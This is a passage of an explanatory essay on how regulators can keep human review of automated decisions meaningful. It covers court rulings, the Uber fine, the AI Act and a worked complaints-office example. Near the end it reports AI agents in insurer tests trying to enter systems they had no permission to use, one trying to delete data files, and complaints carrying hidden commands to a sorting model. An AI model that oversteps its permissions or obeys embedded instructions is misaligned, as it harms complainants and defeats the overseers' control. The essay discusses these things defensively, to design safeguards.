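The ruling matters for regulators that share risk scores. Suppose a national agency scores self-employed childminders and local councils refuse to register nearly everyone with a high score. The agency's score could then count as the decision, even though a council officer signs every refusal. A score that only prompts a visit is less likely to count, because a visit usually has no effect comparable to that of a refusal.

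The court did not say how often the recipient of a score must follow it to count as drawing "strongly" on it, and a high rate of agreement would not by itself show whether officers had checked the score properly. British courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account. The reference to profiling in Article 22A also gives them reason to examine what produced the decision, not just whether someone signed it.

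In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 in October 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. A human rights group submitted them to the French authority, and the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

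The complaints covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts when they detected signs of fraud or when customers' reviews were too low. If low reviews continued, drivers could lose their accounts permanently. They could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and broke the ban in Article 22. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

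Regulators also suspend people while they investigate. If a licensing authority's software automatically suspended a taxi driver after three complaints, he would lose income much as the Uber drivers did, even if an official restored the licence a week later. The software should therefore send the complaints to an official at once, and the official should decide whether to suspend the driver.

Involving staff in the process would not necessarily have protected Uber. In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber had to show what its reviewers did, and a regulator could do that more easily if it kept good records of its reviews.

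### Which tools the AI Act covers

The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They also need to stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

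The Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover most of the inspection and complaints tools in use, such as those that choose which restaurants, care homes or schools to inspect, or that sort ordinary complaints. It does include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. A model like the one the Dutch benefits office used would probably fall under Article 14. Software that classifies emergency calls probably would too, as would some tools that authorities use in criminal investigations, such as those that assess whether evidence is reliable.

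A benefits office's tool for spotting letters from people in danger may fall outside Article 14 because it does not assess eligibility, even though someone could die if it misses a letter. A similar tool would be covered if the office used it to decide whose payments to stop. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU rule on when a person has to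 decide. The AI Act does not cover British regulators' domestic work.

### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's guidance for regulators focuses on the type of decision. The Ministry for Regulation says human involvement matters most in licensing, enforcement, compliance assessments and any other decision that somebody may challenge. This would fairly clearly cover three of the four examples. A care home rating is a compliance assessment, so a person should decide it, even though a company runs the home and the UK's safeguards would not apply.

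It is less clear whether a person must make the decision to close a complaint. The ministry considers AI best suited to work that needs no statutory decision and no judgement about whether somebody is suitable. Its examples are sorting applications by risk, checking whether they are complete, comparing data with known rules and flagging inconsistencies for a person. Ranking complaints fits this description unless the ranking determines which ones go unread. Because a complainant could challenge the closure, the ministry's own principle suggests that a person should decide.

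The ministry also expects officials to be able to explain and defend a decision independently of what the AI suggested. If AI influenced the outcome, people should be able to appeal to a human, and the regulator should have recorded what part the AI played. Under New Zealand's Official Information Act, people and companies affected by a decision can ask how the regulator reached it. They keep this right even when a person was involved in the decision, whereas in the UK a person's involvement removes the safeguards. The rest of the ministry's approach is guidance, so a regulator that ignored it would not automatically be breaking the law.

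From 10 December 2026, organisations in Australia must explain in their privacy policies if a computer program makes or informs decisions that significantly affect individuals, according to the privacy regulator's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (OAIC, 2026). The rule covers programs that only inform decisions, so an agency can't avoid disclosure by having an official approve a program's recommendations. But few people read a privacy policy before they complain, and a general description won't tell them whether AI affected their own case.

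The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, makes a broader promise. The February 2026 version of its *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency statement* says that every use of AI involves "human review or oversight" before ASIC takes any action. The promise covers companies as well as people and applies even when AI only makes a recommendation. ASIC keeps an internal register of its AI tools, with a named owner for each, and a board approves new uses.

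"Review or oversight" could mean an official who reads every file or one who watches a dashboard, and only the first would meet the UK's draft criteria. ASIC also reserves the right not to disclose some of the AI it uses in surveillance and enforcement, perhaps with good reason, since a fraudster who knew what the software looked for could avoid it. But a firm under investigation might then never learn that AI had picked it out, and would find it hard to argue that officials had not checked the tool.

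The promise also depends on what counts as action. If ASIC's software flags a company for investigation, an official should look at the case before anything happens to the company. If the software gives a fraud report a low score and nobody opens it, ASIC has taken no action, so it could keep its promise even though the person who reported the fraud is still waiting for a reply. ASIC also says it does not let AI significantly affect the public without human involvement, which ought to cover an unread report. To remove any doubt, ASIC would have to promise that a person reviews each decision to do nothing as well.

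## Designing review for a complaints service: a worked example

Having a person review every decision to do nothing takes a lot of staff time, so managers will want to know whether a quicker check would work as well. An imaginary regulator receives 100,000 complaints a year. About 1,000 are serious, meaning someone could suffer lasting harm if the regulator doesn't act soon.

Software sorts the complaints as they arrive, marking 20,000 a year as high priority and 80,000 as low. It catches 95% of the 1,000 serious ones, so 950 go to the front of the queue. The other 50 are somewhere among the 80,000 low-priority complaints, or one in every 1,600.

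Officers read all the high-priority complaints. A manager proposes closing the rest with a standard letter and having somebody read a random sample of 1,000 to check that the software is working.

### What a random sample can find

Any one file from the low-priority pile has a 1,599 in 1,600 chance of not being serious. Multiplying together 1,000 of these fractions, one for each file in the sample, gives a chance of about 54% that the manager's check would find none of the 50 missed cases.

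The pile could contain as many as 240 serious complaints even if the sample contained none, which the manager might take as good news. If it did contain 240, the software would be catching only 80% of serious complaints, not 95%.

A reviewer would have to read about 4,800 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 serious complaints the software missed. At ten minutes each, this would take 800 hours, and the reviewer would probably find only three of them. A sample this large can show that the software misses serious complaints, but most of the people whose complaints it missed would still get the standard letter. In the UK, the ICO's draft guidance also doesn't count spot checks as human involvement in the cases nobody checked.

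The office therefore decides that an officer will read every low-priority complaint before closing it. This takes about 13,300 hours a year, or ten officers with 1,320 hours each for the work.

The officers have to read the complaints properly, which is hard to ensure. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, found that most employers thought their software only supported decisions, but in practice hiring managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, a manager trained to review every score concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A complaints officer with a long list of files marked "low" will be tempted to do the same as that manager.

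### Looking for the missed cases

Officers will overlook some of the 50 as well, so the office needs other ways to find them. It can start by sampling the low-priority files whose ratings are most doubtful. The software gives each complaint a score, and its mistakes are likely to be more common just below the threshold. Files with poor scans or very little text are also doubtful. Suppose the 8,000 most doubtful low-priority files contain 30 of the 50 serious complaints. A small quality team that reads 800 of these files can expect to find three serious complaints, and has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This is about twice the chance under the manager's proposal, and the team reads fewer files.

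The team should also read some files that the software scored as clearly harmless, because some of its worst mistakes may be there. But if the team reads 200 of the other 72,000 files and finds no serious complaints, there could still be over a thousand in the 72,000. The weighted sample is therefore much better for learning what kinds of complaint the software misses than for estimating how many it misses.

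A second check of all the low-priority complaints gives a better estimate. The office could run a different tool over them and send whatever it flags to a second officer. If it flags 2,000 files a year and each takes 20 minutes to read, the extra reading takes about 670 hours a year. The first officers shouldn't know which files the second tool has flagged, so that the two checks stay separate.

Suppose the second tool finds 30 serious complaints and the officers find 35, with 21 appearing on both lists. The officers found 21 of the tool's 30, or 70%. If the officers are equally good at finding the complaints the tool missed, their 35 must be 70% of the total, so the total is 50. Together, the two checks have found 44, which leaves about six that neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

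The estimate is too low if the officers and the second tool tend to miss the same complaints. This could happen if developers trained both tools on the office's past decisions, or if both run on the same underlying model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related worry among members of a group that advises UK financial regulators, that errors shared by many firms can spread gradually and become apparent only when somebody compares the firms. Regulators that buy the same sorting tool could likewise all overlook the same kind of complaint, and none would look unusual beside the others.

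The second check can be a simple rule instead of another complicated model. A rule that flags every complaint mentioning a child, a court date or an injury would produce many false alarms, but its mistakes would probably differ from the first tool's. Interest in automated checks is also growing in finance. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, steered banks towards using AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

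The people who complained can find some of the remaining cases. The closing letter should say in one sentence why the office is taking no action and ask whether it has missed a danger, a deadline or a loss of money. A reply should be enough to reopen the case, and a different officer should read it. People should not have to fill in a form or reply within a few days. If 2% of the 80,000 people reply, and each reply takes 20 minutes, the office needs about 530 more hours a year.

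This will work best for people who can write back, so it can't replace the other checks. But it gives the office information that no reviewer could get from the original file, such as the compensation deadline that a woman forgot to mention. The office should keep a list of reopened cases that turned out to be serious, because the software and an officer both missed something in each one.

### Measuring the officers with seeded errors

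Government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures don't measure how many mistakes the checks find.

An office can measure this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. Here, the quality team takes 200 serious complaints from earlier years, changes the names and other details, labels them "low priority" and adds them to the officers' files over the year. If officers spot 140 of the wrong labels, their catch rate is 70%. The margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, since the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200 is 0.032 and the usual margin is roughly twice that.

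Reading the seeded complaints takes officers only about 33 hours because the office already knows the right answers. With a random sample, it has to read 1,600 files to find each serious complaint. If the officers are equally good with real complaints, they find 35 of the 50 and wrongly close the other 15.

The researchers who added mammograms with cancer to a hospital's ordinary workload used much the same method, and airport security services add images of weapons to scans of real bags. Choosing realistic examples is the difficult part for a complaints office. If every seeded complaint says outright that somebody is in danger, officers will score well and still miss complaints that only hint at it. The quality team should therefore include complaints that the software actually missed, such as those from the reopened cases.

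Officers should know that the office seeds errors, but not which files contain them. The office should tell them straight away when they miss one, since feedback was part of the only remedy that worked in the experiments on rare targets. The system must remove each test complaint before anyone contacts the people named in it.

The results are a much more reliable measure of the team than of any individual. Each of the 13 officers gets about 15 seeded complaints a year, and an officer who catches 70% on average could easily catch between 7 and 14 of them. A ranking of officers by these scores would therefore mostly reflect luck.

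The office should also not show officers the software's score until they have recorded their own view, for the same reason that Ofsted's inspectors enter a judgement before they see a draft. The Ministry for Regulation advises regulators to design reviews that make people question an output, not just confirm it. A complaints form could do this by having the officer record the worst thing that might happen if the office did nothing, and any date by which it would happen.

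### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is a poor substitute, even though the case system can calculate it automatically. To illustrate the problem, suppose three teams each read the same 80,000 files, which include 50 serious complaints.

| Team | Labels changed | Override rate | Serious complaints found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 0.09% | 45 |
| Skimming | 70 | 0.09% | 5 |
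| Nervous | 4,000 | 5% | 45 |

The careful and skimming teams have the same override rate, but the careful team finds nine times as many serious complaints. The skimming officers react to alarming words and miss nearly everything else. The nervous team finds no more serious complaints than the careful team and creates thousands of false alarms for colleagues to deal with. Its override rate is more than 50 times higher, which a manager could take as a sign of excellent review or terrible software.

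A high rate can also mean that reviewers are overruling good advice, as the Boston restaurant inspectors often did. Even a team that made no mistakes would change only 50 labels in 80,000.

Officers may change fewer labels because the software has improved or because they have become less careful, and seeded errors help the office tell which. If officers change fewer labels after a software update but still catch 70% of the seeded errors, the software has probably improved. If they catch only 50%, they have probably become less careful.

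### What the software may do alone

The office then writes down which steps always need a person.

| Step | What the software may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a complaint | Send the message | Nothing |
| Raise its priority | Move it to the front at once | Read it that day |
| Mark it as a duplicate | Group it with similar ones | Read both before merging them |
| Close it without investigating | Suggest a reason | Read the complaint and decide |
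| Reopen it | Reopen it whenever the sender asks | Give it to a new officer |
| Decide whether the organisation was at fault | Summarise the evidence | Check the evidence and decide |

The case system should enforce these rules by giving the software no permission to close or merge a file. Instructing the model to follow them is weaker protection, because a complaint could contain a hidden command to treat the message as urgent, and an organisation's reply could contain one to treat the matter as settled.

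DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes this sort of manipulation in tests at a large life insurer. Testers could get AI agents to try to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent without permission to delete anything could have made the same attempt harmlessly.

### A cap on files, and what happens when the office reaches it

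Officers can follow all these rules and still do poor work if they have too many files. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, who gave this as a reason why oversight fails. Commenting on Google's Gmail, he said reviewers "are on a tight schedule", with many cases to get through.

The office therefore limits each officer to 30 low-priority files a day. An officer has about six hours a day for this work. Reading 30 files at ten minutes each takes five hours, which leaves an hour for complaints that need a phone call or a second look. About 364 low-priority complaints arrive on each of the year's 220 working days. Thirteen officers can read 390 a day, so there is a little room for busy weeks.

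If complaints rise by 81%, as the ICO's did in one year, about 660 low-priority complaints arrive each day. Without a cap, each officer would have to read 51 files a day, at seven minutes each. With the cap, each officer still reads 30, and the backlog grows by about 270 a day. After 60 working days, roughly 16,000 complaints are waiting, and a new one takes about eight weeks to reach an officer.

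That is a bad result, but it is probably better than faster review. The pile now contains about 90 serious complaints a year. If officers with seven minutes catch only half of them, they will wrongly close 45, compared with 27 if they keep catching 70%. Wrongly closed complaints also disappear from the office's figures, while the board and the newspapers will easily see a queue of 16,000.

The office can't stop people from complaining, but it can slow the flow of files to its officers. It should put new low-priority complaints in a dated queue, tell each sender when an officer is likely to read theirs, and ask the sender again about danger and deadlines. The second tool should search the queue every night, so that a serious complaint has another chance to move up. Managers then have to find more staff or reduce demand, and may not raise the cap instead.

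There will be strong pressure to raise the cap anyway, because a manager can do that in an afternoon, while recruiting an officer takes months. Only the board should be able to change it, after seeing the latest results from the seeded complaints.

Public bodies have used limits like this before, including Australia's welfare department before Robodebt and the Dutch benefits office. The Dutch office paid the applicants it had no time to check, so the limit did them no harm. But people get no help when a complaints office leaves out their complaints, so the office needs a rule for the files above the cap.

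### Records and switching the tool off

For each closed complaint, the office should keep the software's label and score, the version that produced them, the officer's name, the documents the officer opened and a sentence explaining the decision. The version number is easy to forget, but if the office later learns that one version misread handwritten letters, it can use the number to find and recheck every complaint that version sorted. Without it, the office might have to search a whole year's files.

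The office should also decide in advance what will make it stop using the software. The Bank of England reports that members of its group suggested a similar approach for new kinds of AI in finance. A firm would identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signs, work out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls it had already chosen. In July, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank is exploring "kill switches" for AI used in trading.

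The complaints office could switch its software off when:

- the yearly sample of 800 doubtful files, which should contain about three serious complaints, contains eight or more, something that would happen by chance only about one year in 100;
- the supplier has changed the model, or the office has changed its complaint form, and nobody has repeated the tests;
- somebody has come to serious harm after the software gave their complaint a low priority, until the office knows whether other complaints have the same problem; or
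- the software has tried to do something it has no permission to do.

A fall in the officers' catch rate calls for a different response, because turning off the software wouldn't make them more attentive. If they spot fewer than 30 of the 50 seeded complaints in a quarter, the office should lower the cap and find out why. A team with a true catch rate of 70% will fall below this level by chance in about one quarter in 20.

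The Ministry for Regulation recommends designing pilots so that a regulator can stop them without disrupting its main work, and this should remain possible after the pilot ends. In this office, officers already read the 80,000 low-priority complaints. If the software is turned off, they also have to do a first reading of the 20,000 it would have moved to the front, which adds about 280 hours a month. The office can manage that for a while with overtime.

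Under the manager's original plan, nobody read the low-priority complaints. Switching off the software would have created a year's work for almost 13 officers the office had never hired, so managers would have had a strong reason to keep it running even if it was faulty. An office can test whether it could cope without the software by turning it off for one day every few months, which would also give officers practice at sorting complaints themselves.

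### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these checks rest on the assumption that human review can make the software acceptable. Green doubts this. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't do what is expected of them. He also argued that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools they might otherwise have rejected.

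Suppose a supplier offers the office cheaper software that catches only 70% of serious complaints, leaving 300 of them in the low-priority pile instead of 50. When a board member asks about those 300, the manager replies that an officer reads every file. This is true with either tool, so it makes them sound equally safe. But officers who catch 70% of the serious complaints in the pile would wrongly close 90 with the cheaper tool and 15 with the better one, before any second check.

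The promise also makes it easy for the supplier and the manager to avoid blame. If somebody is hurt, the supplier can point out that an officer took the final decision, and the manager can point to the policy that required the officer to read the file. This leaves the blame with the officer, who had ten minutes to review a case labelled "low".

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It must then submit its justification for democratic public review and get approval before adopting the algorithm.

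In the first stage, the complaints office would compare the software with something simpler, such as three questions on the complaint form about danger, deadlines and money. It would also run a trial with seeded complaints before launch, so that the board knew the officers' catch rate when it decided. In the second stage, the office would have to publish the results and get approval from an elected body, perhaps a committee of parliament.

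The ICO's consultation on its complaints framework shows why the order matters. According to the campaigners, the ICO didn't estimate how many complaints it would set aside, so people could comment on the criteria but not on how many complainants would lose out.

Public approval has weaknesses too. An elected government introduced Robodebt, and approval by politicians who wanted the savings might not have stopped it, although publishing the 2014 legal warnings might have. Approval is also slow, and suppliers now replace models every few months. A committee could therefore approve limits instead of a particular version, such as a maximum number of serious complaints that the office may wrongly close. The office could then change models without asking again, as long as its tests showed it was still within them.

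### Accountability for the whole system

Financial regulators have been moving in a similar direction, mainly because AI agents take too many steps for people to approve each one. At meetings in late 2025, banks and insurers told the Bank of England (2026) that agents challenged the idea of having a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

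In May 2026, officials from the Bank and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a person in each loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They thought that checking individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms should instead make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI. Another version of the article attributes the remarks to an official from Iosco, the international body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB.

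The FSB still supported human review in its final guidance in October, which called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers that make an AI agent seek a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is voluntary and written for financial firms, so it doesn't set out what a complaints office should do.

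The officials' argument is convincing for many of a bank's own risks. If a bank's software wrongly approves a few payments, the bank can set the losses against what it saves elsewhere, so it makes sense to judge the system by its total results. The complaints office does very well by that standard, since its software, officers and second tool find 994 of the 1,000 serious complaints if they perform as expected.

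But the other six people gain nothing from the 994 successes. Each needs someone who can listen to a fact the system missed and change the outcome. A senior manager who answers for the whole process doesn't do this, and neither does a committee that approved the software a year earlier. The 80,000 people whose complaints are low priority also have an interest in a proper decision, even though hardly any of their complaints are serious.

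The closing letter gives the officer's name and reason, so the complainant has something specific to dispute and somebody to dispute it with. Checks on the system can't provide that. Green could object that a tired officer with ten minutes isn't much of a decision-maker, and he would be right when the officer misreads a complaint. Even a conscientious officer can't discover that the software is missing 300 complaints instead of 50.

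The office therefore needs a named officer for each decision and a named senior manager for the system. The manager should answer for the software, the cap and the officers' catch rate, and should publish the estimate that the office still misses six serious complaints a year. If one of these ends in tragedy, the officer who closed it shouldn't take all the blame, because the office knew its officers would miss some and chose how much time to give them. Giving officers 20 minutes per file instead of 10 might reduce the number missed, but would require about 13 more officers.
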